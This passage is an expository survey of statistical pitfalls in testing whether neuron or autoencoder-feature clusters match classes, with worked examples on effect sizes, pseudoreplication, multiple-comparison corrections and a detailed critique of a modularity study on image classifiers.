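Li and colleagues reported a far larger number when they compared two ways of clustering about 16,000 autoencoder features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One groups features that fire together, and the other groups features that point in similar directions. To form the first kind of cluster, which they call lobes, they ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens.

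Besides calculating the AMI, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. They tested it on features left out of its training and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies for the individual lobes.

They tested each score against its own null. For the AMI, they shuffled the labels obtained by clustering features by direction. For the classifier, they replaced the features' directions with random ones and retrained it. The real AMI was 954 standard deviations above the mean for shuffled labels, and the real accuracy was 74 above the mean for random directions. They concluded that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

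The scores themselves are much less dramatic. The paper does not print them, but in the first version by Li and colleagues the scale of the AMI histogram ends at 0.06. A rough calculation gives the same value. If there are two lobes of equal size among *N* features, the standard deviation of the AMI under shuffling is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,N\ln 2}$$

With 16,000 features, the standard deviation of the shuffled scores is about 0.000064, and 954 times that is 0.061. An AMI of 0.06 between two equal divisions means that about 64% of the features fall on the matching side, compared with 50% by chance. The score is so many standard deviations from chance mostly because there are so many features, which makes the shuffled scores vary very little.

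The classifier may have found a stronger relation. The scale for its accuracy runs from 0.5, the accuracy of guessing between two lobes, to 0.8. The classifier could well do better than the clusters because it uses the directions that best separate the lobes. An algorithm that clusters by direction has no information about the lobes and may divide the features in some other way.

The features are also not independent. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters of autoencoder features that fire together, often for related meanings of a word, and concluded that researchers cannot always treat such features as independent. This dependence could make the figure of 954 standard deviations too high, but it can't account for the whole result. If the 16,000 features were 1,600 sets of ten copies, the standard deviation under a fair shuffle would be ten times as large, and an AMI of 0.06 would still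 be about 95 standard deviations above zero. Direction and firing are therefore almost certainly related, but what causes the relation is still an open question.

Part of the relation between direction and firing may be almost automatic. A feature fires when the model's activations match the pattern the autoencoder has learned for it, so features with similar directions are likely to fire on similar text. In an appendix, Li and colleagues show that a feature does tend to fire together with its nearest neighbours in direction. This tendency could raise the AMI above zero even if the features formed no large lobes. Neither null preserves it, because shuffled labels and random directions both destroy every relation between direction and firing. A stricter control would repeat the analysis with an autoencoder trained on a randomized language model.

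### Could firing frequency explain the lobes?

Another possible explanation is that the lobes partly separate features that fire often from features that fire rarely. If firing frequency were also related to the features' directions, this would produce agreement between lobes and directions. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

There is reason to expect that a feature's lobe is related to how often the feature fires. The researchers measured how strongly two features fire together with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Phi corrects for the overlap that frequent features would have by chance, but its maximum depends on how similar the two frequencies are. If one feature is active in 1% of text blocks and another in 50%, their phi can't exceed 0.10, even if the rarer feature never fires without the other. Two features that are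 both active in 1% of blocks can have a phi of 1. Clustering by phi may therefore tend to group features of similar frequency.

How often a feature fires also seems to be related to its direction. In the paper's appendix, the researchers sort the features of another autoencoder on the same layer by how often they fire, and plot where their directions lie among the model's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The plot dips in the last third of the ordering, where the features align more with the leading components than the rest do. The researchers call this dip "intriguing" and report that other autoencoders for the same family of models look similar.

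The contents of the lobes are some evidence against a pure frequency effect. One lobe was the most active lobe mainly on computer code and mathematics, and all five measures of firing together that the researchers tried produced such a lobe. However, they formed the lobes from features that fire together within documents, so differences between the lobes across types of document are unsurprising. The paper gives no null hypothesis for this comparison, and code could also contain an unusual mixture of frequent and rare features.

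A restricted shuffle could show how much of the agreement comes from firing frequency. The researcher would sort the 16,000 features by how often they fire, split them into 20 bins of 800, and shuffle the direction-based cluster labels only within each bin. This would preserve any agreement that comes from frequency. If the shuffled AMI stayed close to 0.06, frequency would explain nearly all of the result, and if it fell close to zero, frequency would explain almost none of it. The same method works for neurons in an image classifier, binned by average activation instead.

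## When does a small p-value mislead?

A p-value can overstate the evidence even when the null hypothesis is sensible. The sample may be so large that even a trivial relation is statistically significant, or the neurons may be near-copies that the test counts as separate evidence. The researcher may also have studied only one network, or picked the result from many.

### Weak relations in large samples

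The quickest test of a contingency table is the chi-squared test, which needs no shuffling. It uses the chi-squared statistic, from which Cramér's V is also calculated. If clusters and classes are unrelated and the neurons are independent, the statistic approximately follows a known distribution that depends on the degrees of freedom, (clusters − 1) × (classes − 1). For the 60-neuron table, chi-squared is 19.2 with 4 degrees of freedom, and *p* is about 0.0007.

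Now suppose the layer had 6,000 neurons in exactly the same proportions.

| | 60 neurons | 6,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 19.2 | 1,920 |
| p-value | 0.0007 | about 10⁻⁴¹⁴ |
| ARI | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Cramér's V | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval for V | 0.17 to 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.42 |

The p-value shrinks by more than 400 orders of magnitude, but the relation is no stronger. (The ARI rises slightly because its correction for chance gets smaller.) The larger sample only makes the estimate of the relation's strength more precise, as the narrower intervals show. The intervals come from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the statistic when a relation of a given strength exists. They also assume independent neurons.

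With 6,000 neurons, a V of 0.03 would be significant at the 0.05 level. We would see a V of this size if 3% of the neurons followed the classes and the rest had no relation to them. The ARI would be about 0.0005. Readers can see that the relation is negligible from an effect size with an interval, but not from "*p* < 0.05".

In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) give the same warning about their own test, which compares labels directly with a network's connections. In artificial networks, the test could detect relevant labels even when the communities were too faint for any algorithm to find from the connections alone. In a friendship network of lawyers, four of the five attributes tested were significant at the 0.05 level, so a significant result did not single out one attribute as the basis of the friendships. Neuron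 clusters could likewise be significantly related to class, colour and brightness at once.

A very small p-value can occur even when the average effect is in the wrong direction. Hod and colleagues clustered VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 by their weights and tested whether removing a cluster did more class-specific damage than removing random neurons. The p-value was 2 × 10⁻²⁹, but the effect measure was 0.407, where 1 means no difference. If every cluster had that score, removing any one of them would do only about a quarter as much class-specific damage as removing random neurons.

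The two results are compatible because the p-value depends on how each cluster ranks against its random groups, and the test is especially sensitive to clusters that rank near the top. An excess of highly class-specific clusters can make *p* tiny even when the typical cluster is less class-specific than random neurons. The researchers' method of combining results from five networks also magnifies the exponent. Their formula turns a mean p-value of about one in a million across the networks into 2 × 10⁻²⁹. They count such results as positive because the method has found some specialized clusters. That is reasonable, but it supports a claim about some clusters, not clusters in general. A plot of all the clusters' scores would show the difference.

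### Neurons that repeat one another

The chi-squared test treats every neuron as a separate observation, although neurons that are near-copies of each other provide mostly the same evidence. Treating dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

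Survey statisticians have a simple correction for this problem, because people from the same household or village also tend to give similar answers. If observations come in groups of *g*, and two members of a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of a total is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (g - 1)\rho$$

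Suppose the 60 neurons form six groups of ten. For each cell of the table, a neuron gets a 1 if it falls in that cell and a 0 otherwise. If these values have a correlation of 0.5 between neurons in the same group, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 60 neurons carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Dividing 19.2 by 5.5 gives a chi-squared of 3.49, and *p* rises from 0.0007 to about 0.48.

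This figure is approximate because the division assumes that every pair within a group has the same correlation in every cell, and because the chi-squared distribution is unreliable with the equivalent of 11 neurons spread over nine cells. The correction is unnecessary if the neurons in a group share a preferred class but are scattered over the clusters at random.

Estimating *ρ* is harder than applying the formula, because neurons also share cells when clusters follow the classes. Correcting with a *ρ* estimated from the table could therefore remove part of the relation that the researcher is testing. The groups should come from information outside the table, such as nearly identical incoming weights.

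Shuffling whole groups avoids the need for *ρ*, but six independent groups are too few to reach the 0.05 level if each of the three clusters consists of two whole groups. There are only 15 ways to divide six groups into three pairs, so the p-value can't fall below 1/15, or 0.067, however well the clusters match the classes. If the neurons have no clear groups, the researcher can shuffle the image labels instead.

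### One network is a sample of one

Even 6,000 independent neurons from one network can only support a conclusion about that network. A claim about an architecture, such as "VGG networks develop class-specific clusters", needs a sample of networks trained independently, each with a different seed (the number that determines the random starting weights).

Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each of their smaller networks but used a single pretrained copy of each ImageNet model. One test on VGG-16 gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷, but that result applies to only one set of trained weights. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, uses training seeds as its units of replication and notes that 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 independent seeds.

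To summarize several networks, the researcher calculates one score for each and treats those scores as the data. Suppose five networks have ARIs of 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.16 after subtracting each network's average for shuffled image labels. The mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.022. With so few networks, the 95% interval uses the *t* distribution:

$$0.13 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.022}{\sqrt{5}}$$

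or about 0.10 to 0.16. The range in which a sixth network would probably fall is wider, about 0.06 to 0.20. Pooling the neurons of all five networks into one table would give a narrower interval, but it would leave out the variation between networks.

A permutation test can use the same five numbers. If the architecture's clusters match the classes no better than chance, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, so five positive differences give a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six networks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses this test and points out that it requires the differences to be symmetric about zero, which is a stronger condition than having a mean of zero.

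Training more networks does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of images. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity, using five seeds per training method. In one brain region, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.002. But the uncertainty from sampling images was much larger, and the interval for the difference between untrained and conventionally trained networks ran from −0.014 to 0.004. A study of neuron clusters should therefore resample the images as well as train several networks.

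### Would the same clusters appear again?

Clusters can be significantly related to the classes and still change when the researcher repeats the analysis. To check clusters built from activations, the researcher can split the images into random halves, cluster the neurons on each half, and calculate the ARI between the two results. Clusters built from weights do not depend on the images, so the researcher can vary the random starting points of k-means instead. Resampling the neurons with replacement would make the clustering look more stable than it is, because copies of the same neuron always land in the same cluster.

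The number of clusters is another choice to vary. For comparing 8 clusters with 16, homogeneity computed with the 8 clusters as the classes is a better score than the ARI.

The researcher should also check whether the conclusion changes with the number of clusters. Hod and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with 8, 12 and 16 clusters. For the weight-based clusters, the effect measure for class-specific damage was 0.270, 0.388 and 0.407, well below 1 each time. Their measure of how strongly a single synthetic image could excite a cluster was less stable, going from 1.011, about the same as random neurons, to 0.959 and then 0.871. Hod and colleagues describe their results as generally consistent across cluster numbers, but the direction of this last effect depends on the number chosen.

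Comparing clusters between separately trained networks is harder, because neuron 12 in one network doesn't necessarily correspond to neuron 12 in another. The researcher first has to match neurons, for example by pairing those whose activations correlate strongly on the same images. Some pairs will match well by luck, since each match is the best of many candidates. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a correction that Gurnee and colleagues used on GPT-2 models. They took each neuron's highest correlation with the neurons of another network, then subtracted its highest correlation with randomly rotated versions of those neurons.

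Stability at one scale may not hold at a larger one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched between two sparse autoencoders that had 512 features each and were trained with different seeds. With 32,768 features each, only 54.5% matched.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the stability of circuits, which are small sets of connections that supposedly carry out a task in a language model. They resampled the input texts with replacement 100 times and searched for the circuit each time. The average Jaccard score between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their connections. The researchers tentatively propose reporting a circuit as stable only if the average is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples. A researcher could calculate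 the same score for each neuron cluster and its best match, although the 0.8 threshold would be just as tentative there.

The analyst's choices may matter more than seeds and data. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit behind one grammatical task in GPT-2 small, using thousands of combinations of published settings. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a result, two chosen at random led to different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the second most common in late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered the disagreement by 14 percentage points, while fixing the seed, which selected the test prompts, lowered it by only 0.1.

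This study covers one small model and one task. But researchers who cluster neurons also choose among similarity measures, algorithms and rules for assigning classes, so they face the same risk. Mahale does not calculate p-values across the settings, because the settings are a planned grid rather than an independent sample. By the same reasoning, if clusters match the classes under 50 of 60 settings, those matches are not 50 independent test results.

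### Testing every cluster against every class

Suppose a researcher tests each of 16 clusters for a preference for each of ten classes, making 160 tests. If no cluster prefers any class, about eight tests will be significant at the 0.05 level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/160, or about 0.0003. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. But a permutation test with 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001, so no result could pass. The researcher would need at least 3,199 shuffles.

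The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *j* with *j* × 0.05/*m*. The largest p-value that is within its limit becomes the cut-off, and every result up to the cut-off counts as significant. Here are eight invented p-values, one for each of eight clusters tested for a preference for cats:

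| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01250 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.01875 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.02500 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.03750 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.04375 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.05000 | No | No |

Without correction, six clusters would pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps four, including the third, whose p-value exceeds its own limit but lies below the cut-off of 0.024. Bonferroni would keep only the first.

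Hod and colleagues used this procedure with a false discovery rate of 5% and got a cut-off of 0.025, which means that about half of all their tests passed. They note that the procedure relies on independent experiments. Their tests were not fully independent, because they clustered the same networks in four different ways, but the procedure also tolerates some kinds of positive dependence.

A maximum-statistic permutation test accounts for dependence between the scores. For each shuffle of the image labels, the researcher calculates all 160 scores and records only the highest. A score from the real labels is significant if it exceeds 95% of these recorded maxima. Like Bonferroni, this limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but 999 shuffles are enough because each score is compared with the maxima. The researcher first has to put the scores on the same scale, for instance by measuring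 how many standard deviations each one is from its shuffled mean. Otherwise, the clusters with the noisiest scores would set the threshold for all the others.

For 160 independent tests with normally distributed scores, the maximum-statistic test's threshold would be about 3.4 standard deviations, almost the same as Bonferroni's. If the clusters' responses overlapped so much that there were effectively only 40 independent tests, the threshold would fall to about 3.0, while Bonferroni's would stay at 3.4. The maximum-statistic test is better for claims about a particular cluster, such as "cluster 7 prefers cats". The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a first search, in which a few false leads do little harm.

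Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* divides 290 tests into seven families of 10 to 150 tests and corrects within each. This is more lenient than correcting for all 290 at once, so researchers should choose the families before they see the results.

The highest of many scores also tends to overstate the true effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends reporting both uncorrected estimates and Bonferroni-corrected intervals, so that readers can see how much selection matters. Correcting for selection doesn't help if the test uses the wrong null hypothesis.

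### Choosing and testing on the same data

Researchers often run more tests than they report. Suppose someone tries five different numbers of clusters in each of 12 layers and publishes only the combination whose clusters best match the classes. If the 60 results were independent and the clusters were unrelated to the classes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 95%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

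Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use "double dipping" to mean selecting something and then analysing the selection with the same data. In a simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, two conditions had the same true effect on the brain. Selecting the brain region with the same data used for the test produced a significant difference between the conditions (*p* < 0.01), but selecting it with independent data removed the distortion. Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, reports that the researchers found double dipping in 57 of 134 brain-scan papers published in five leading journals in one year.

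Researchers can make the same mistake when they identify a neuron's preferred class. Even if a neuron responds equally to ten classes, one class will have the highest measured mean by chance. If the researcher tests that class against the others on the same images, the preference will be significant at the 0.05 level about 40% of the time.

One remedy is to repeat the whole search in every shuffle. If the researcher chose the best of 60 combinations of settings for the real labels, they do the same for each set of shuffled labels, then compare the best score for the real labels with the best scores for the shuffled labels. This is the maximum-statistic test again, with combinations of settings in place of pairs of clusters and classes. It works only if the researcher includes every combination they tried, even those they abandoned early.

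The other remedy is to split the images in half. The researcher forms the clusters and makes every choice on one half, writes down a claim such as "cluster 7 in layer 5 responds most to cats", and tests it once on the other half. The same neurons respond to both halves, so the members of cluster 7 can be fixed before the test. The split fails if near-duplicate photographs or frames from the same video end up in both halves, or if the researcher revises the claim after seeing the second half.

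Near-copies of neurons remain a problem after the split. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, discusses a similar circularity, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery. He recommends testing a proposed discovery against a model that already includes the known facts. Shuffling the image labels provides such a test for neuron clusters.

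Splitting the neurons instead of the images creates a different problem, which *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) explains for clustered data in general. Suppose a researcher clusters half of the neurons, assigns each neuron in the other half to the most similar cluster, and tests whether the clusters differ using only that second half. The test uses the same activations that determined the assignments, so the groups will differ even if the data are pure noise. In simulations with 100 points of random noise, an ordinary test produced far too many small p-values both with and without the split.

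Their solution, selective inference, calculates how often a difference this large would appear among only those datasets that would have produced the same clusters. In one of their examples, two clusters had means 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have found the same two clusters only if the distance was at least 2.8. The observed distance should therefore be compared only with distances of at least 2.8. Suppose, for illustration, that the data have two features and that noise alone would produce a distance of at least *d* with probability exp(−*d*²/2). The ordinary p-value for a distance of 4 is then about 0.00034. Dividing this by 0.0198, the probability of a distance of at least 2.8, gives a selective p-value of about 0.017.

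Later papers extend the method to other cases. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) covers k-means, which many neuron studies use, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) covers comparisons among several clusters. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) comes closest to a test of whether two clusters differ in mean activation for one class.

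However, these methods are hard to apply to neurons. Gao and colleagues' model assumes that the clustered objects vary independently, with normally distributed noise of equal size, which is not true of neurons in the same layer. Even a valid test's null hypothesis would almost certainly be false, because neurons respond differently and clustering by activation separates those that differ. For most claims about classes, it is simpler and safer to split the images or to repeat the search in every shuffle.

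## Do clusters in image classifiers follow the classes?

The main early evidence comes from *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021), another version of *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They studied six image classifiers. Some clusters were unusually important to a network's accuracy, but the clusters were almost never more class-specific than random neurons.

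### The networks and their clusters

The smallest networks classified handwritten digits. One kind had four fully connected hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the other had three convolutional layers of 64 channels each. A VGG network with 13 convolutional layers classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers trained five copies of each of these three networks and downloaded one trained copy each of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, which classify ImageNet photographs.

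They clustered each network in four ways, taking the graph's edges from either the weights or the correlations between activations, and dividing either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. Clusters from the whole network can span several layers. Because early and late layers respond to different things, the researchers split these clusters by layer and treated each piece as a separate cluster.

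They matched each cluster's 19 random groups to its size and layer because removing 50 neurons usually does more harm than removing five, and some layers are more easily damaged than others. They excluded single-neuron clusters and clusters that filled a whole layer.

### Four measures of what a cluster does

Two of the measures come from removing the cluster:

- **Accuracy drop** is the fall in accuracy over all test images. The researchers call a cluster with a large drop "important".
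- **Class range** is, as before, the largest fall in accuracy for any class minus the smallest.

The other two come from a synthetic image. An algorithm starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels to maximize the cluster's total activation, counting strongly negative activations as well as positive ones.

- **Visualization score** is the total activation that the algorithm reaches, which is high if a single image can excite the whole cluster.
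- **Output entropy** measures how undecided the network's answer to the synthetic image is. If the network gives class $k$ the probability $q_k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$. This is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. Low entropy suggests that the cluster's ideal image belongs to one class.

A cluster can have a clear function without being specific to one class. In one demonstration, the researchers placed two half-width digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. A cluster that responds to the left digit is useful, but it can't be specific to a class, because any left digit can appear in an image of any class.

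### From ranks to p-values

The researchers ranked each cluster among its 19 random groups and turned the rank into a percentile. A cluster that beats all 19 gets 0.025, the next rank gets 0.075, and the last gets 0.975. They then combined the percentiles $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of a network's *n* clusters into a Fisher statistic:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A cluster in first place contributes 3.69 to this average, one in tenth place 0.74, and one in last place 0.03. If the clusters are no different from random groups, every rank is equally likely and the expected value is 0.98, according to Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), which includes the study. Higher values mean that unusually many clusters rank near the top.

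To get a p-value for the network, the researchers multiplied *F* by 2*n* and compared the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. With 50 clusters, for example, an *F* of 1.30 gives a p-value of about 0.024.

For the networks with five copies, they averaged the five p-values and calculated a combined p-value, which is the probability that five random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average at least that low. Five p-values of 0.2 are each weak evidence, but their combined p-value is 0.008. If one copy has a p-value near 1, the average can't be much below 0.2, so the combined p-value can't be much below 0.008 however strong the other four results are.

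This produced 80 p-values, 20 for each measure, which the researchers corrected with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

### Important clusters, but not class clusters

The table counts the tests that passed after correction, and the tests in which the average effect favoured the clusters over random neurons.

| Measure | Tests passed | Average effect favoured clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 19 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
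| Visualization score | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Output entropy | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Class range | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The networks therefore contained more clusters of high importance than expected by chance, but in most conditions the average cluster was less important than random neurons. The results for class were much weaker, and in every condition removing a cluster did less class-specific damage on average than removing random neurons.

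The class-range results were especially clear for VGG-16, whose four clusterings had Fisher statistics between 0.49 and 0.70, well below the 0.98 expected by chance. A statistic of 0.49 requires an average percentile of at least 0.61, so that clustering's clusters ranked, on average, in the less class-specific half. If every cluster had the same effect, the effect measures of 0.79 to 0.88 would mean that class ranges were about 65% to 78% as large as those of random groups. ResNet-18 was much closer to chance, with effect measures of 0.96 to 0.98.

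One possible reason is that activation-based clusters group neurons by their responses, and Lange and colleagues found that such clusters agree little with clusters based on neurons' effects.

The evidence that clusters share visual features is also weaker than 15 passes out of 20 make it look. The highest effect measures, 1.33 and 1.38, came from CIFAR-10 networks clustered by activations. Neurons whose activations rise and fall together are easy to excite with a single image, so part of this result follows from the clustering method. Clustering by weights is a fairer test, and it gave effect measures of 0.87 and 1.01 for the same networks and between 1.04 and 1.10 for VGG-16 and VGG-19.

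### A significant result with an effect in the wrong direction

Both passes for class range came from the CIFAR-10 networks clustered by weights. One is the result mentioned earlier, which had a tiny p-value but an effect measure of only 0.41. Its Fisher statistic was 2.12, and the algorithm had divided the whole network at once.

The researchers attribute this to a minority of highly class-specific clusters, which strongly affect the Fisher statistic. Suppose 15 of a network's 50 clusters rank first out of 20 when compared with random groups of neurons, and the other 35 rank 15th. The Fisher statistic is then 1.33, with a p-value of about 0.015. If the effect measure is 1.3 for the 15 clusters and 0.6 for the others, the average is 0.81. The test is significant even though most clusters are less class-specific than random groups of neurons.

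However, a few extreme clusters can't explain a statistic as high as 2.12. A cluster contributes more than 1 to the effect measure if its class range is above the mean of its random groups. Since the effect measure averages 0.41, at most 41% of the clusters can contribute that much. Even if all of them ranked first, they would bring the Fisher statistic to only about 1.50. To make up the difference, the other 59% would have to rank about as well as random groups despite having class ranges of almost zero, which is possible only if many of the random groups also had class ranges near zero.

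A more likely explanation is that removing a few of the random groups severely damaged the network. Suppose 17 of a cluster's 19 random groups have a class range of one percentage point, and the other two, which cause the severe damage, have a range of 65 points. The mean is then 7.7 points. A cluster with a class range of two points has a larger range than 17 of the 19 groups, so it ranks third and contributes 2.08 to the Fisher statistic. Its effect measure is 4/9.7, or 0.41. A network made up of such clusters would come very close to both published figures, even though none of its clusters would be strongly class-specific.

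Ties could have a similar effect. If removing a cluster does no damage, and neither does removing most of its random groups, the cluster's rank depends on how the software orders equal values. A plot of the class ranges for every cluster and its random groups would show which explanation is right. The disagreement also appeared with 8 and 12 clusters, where the Fisher statistics were 1.94 and 2.01.

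### Could the design have hidden class clusters?

Class range depends on how much total damage a removal does, as well as on which classes it harms. Suppose removing some neurons has no class-specific effect but makes 3% of images newly wrong and 1% newly right. With 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, as in the ImageNet validation set, chance alone would produce a class range of about 18 points. If the removal made 12% newly wrong and 4% newly right, the range would be about 36 points.

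Severe damage distorts the measure in other ways. The damaged network may assign every image to the same class. If a CIFAR-10 network had 85% accuracy in every class and now labels every image "frog", accuracy rises by 15 points for frogs and falls by 85 points for every other class. The class range is then 100 points, even if the removed neurons had nothing to do with frogs. If accuracy instead falls to zero in every class, the range shows only how much the classes differed in accuracy before the removal.

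This problem probably makes the negative result for VGG-16 stronger. Its clusters did more total damage than random groups, with effect measures from 1.06 to 1.21, so they should have had larger class ranges if range simply grows with damage, unless the damage was so severe that the range had begun to shrink. The CIFAR-10 clusters with the effect measure of 0.41 did less total damage than random groups, which could explain part of their low class range. A better control would compare each cluster with random groups that lower overall accuracy by about the same amount.

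The tests also wrongly assume that the clusters in a network are independent. Within a layer, a neuron assigned to one cluster can't belong to another, and pieces of the same cluster in neighbouring layers are strongly connected. If 50 clusters came in pairs that always had the same rank, there would be only 25 independent results, and the p-value for a Fisher statistic of 1.30 would be about 0.075 instead of 0.024. A researcher can avoid this assumption by randomly dividing the whole layer into groups of the same sizes as the clusters many times, calculating the average score each time, and giving the real clustering's average a single rank among these random averages. Such dependence usually makes a test too easy to pass, so it can't easily explain why the class tests failed.

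Nineteen random groups are enough to test a network with many clusters, but too few to identify which clusters are special. Among 100 clusters with no special role, about five would beat all 19 groups by chance. Using so few groups also makes the effect measure less reliable, because it depends on their mean. If one random group in 20 wrecks the network, a sample of 19 has a 38% chance of containing none of them. Two clusters with the same class range could therefore get very different effect measures.

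Another limitation is that the researchers clustered only the convolutional layers of the convolutional networks. VGG-16 has fully connected layers between these and its output, where class-specific clusters might be most likely. An undated conference abstract, *Towards data-driven segregation of class subnetworks in artificial and biological neural networks*, describes groups of neurons whose activity could be predicted from one another. The groups were more class-specific in deeper layers, although those for different classes overlapped. However, this limitation does not apply to the fully connected digit networks, whose clusters also failed every class-range test.

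Hod and colleagues also checked whether near-copies of neurons explained their results. They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should leave fewer near-copies. According to one table, the class-range effect measures rose from 0.41–0.70 to 1.00–1.08, which would mean the clusters were no longer less class-specific than random neurons. But the paper prints exactly the same numbers for these networks in its table of visualization results. The standard errors of these numbers are much closer to those of the other visualization results, so the true class-range figures are probably missing.

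An independent replication could settle some of these questions, but there does not seem to be one. Filan's thesis gives the same results as the original study. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper by the same team, concludes that image classifiers are often "highly clusterable and locally specialized", but "specialized" here does not necessarily mean specialized by class.

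The evidence is also limited to older kinds of network. None of the six networks was a vision transformer, a newer design that splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

### Grouping neurons and images together

In 2019, Lu and Martin Ester used a different method that doesn't require assigning each neuron a preferred class. They made a table with a row for each neuron in a hidden layer and a column for each image. Each cell contained an attribution, the neuron's estimated contribution to the network's prediction for that image. A biclustering algorithm then grouped the rows and columns at the same time to find sets of neurons that contribute to the predictions for the same sets of images.

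Each group of neurons therefore has its own group of images. Since every image has a true label, a researcher can compare the image groups with the classes using a score such as AMI. Lu and Ester report that only a small subset of neurons mattered for each group of images, and that the images in a group had "surprisingly coherent feature patterns". They also report that removing neurons showed that the neuron groups were critical for telling images apart.

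This is a promising way to look for class-related neurons, but clusters can match the classes partly because of how attributions are calculated. Lu lists several attribution methods, including DeepLIFT and conductance, which usually measure a neuron's contribution to the predicted class. In the last hidden layer, a simple attribution is the neuron's activation times its weight to that class. All images that the network classifies as dogs then share the same "dog" weights, so their columns can look alike even if their activations differ.

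To check for this, a researcher could choose an output at random for each image, recalculate the attributions for that output and run the biclustering again. If the image groups now match the randomly chosen outputs, the weights are creating at least part of the agreement. As Filan points out, Lu and Ester also did not show that trained networks are more modular than untrained ones or networks with shuffled weights.

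### Recent studies that start from the classes

Several newer studies use class labels to find neurons that matter for particular classes. This can show that such neurons exist, but not that a clustering algorithm would group them together.

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) selects the most influential neurons in each layer for each image, then counts how often each neuron is selected for images of a given class. In the vision transformer ViT-B-16, some neurons contributed more to specific classes, and the model used similar neurons for classes with similar meanings. This suggests that groups of neurons serve several related classes, rather than each class having a separate module.

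*NeurFlow* (2025) comes closer to clustering. It groups neurons that capture similar visual features and links the groups into a tree that shows how they contribute to one another. But the researcher chooses a class before building each tree, so each tree belongs to a class by design.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) makes the clearest recent comparison with random neurons, though in an audio model instead of an image classifier. It used labels to find class-specific neurons. On recordings of emotional speech, switching off these neurons lowered accuracy for anger and happiness but changed it little for the other emotions. Switching off random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes. Selective damage also occurs in some networks trained to be modular, such as the one in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026),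 where suppressing face-selective units harms face recognition.

Researchers could relate these studies to clusters by checking whether neurons specific to the same class fall into the same clusters. Suppose a layer of 256 neurons has 16 clusters of 16, and the labels identify 30 cat neurons. If the clusters were unrelated to cats, the cluster with the most cat neurons would contain about four. Finding 12 in one cluster would be strong evidence of a relation, provided that the clusters also passed a test with shuffled image labels.

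## Do clusters in language models follow tasks and skills?

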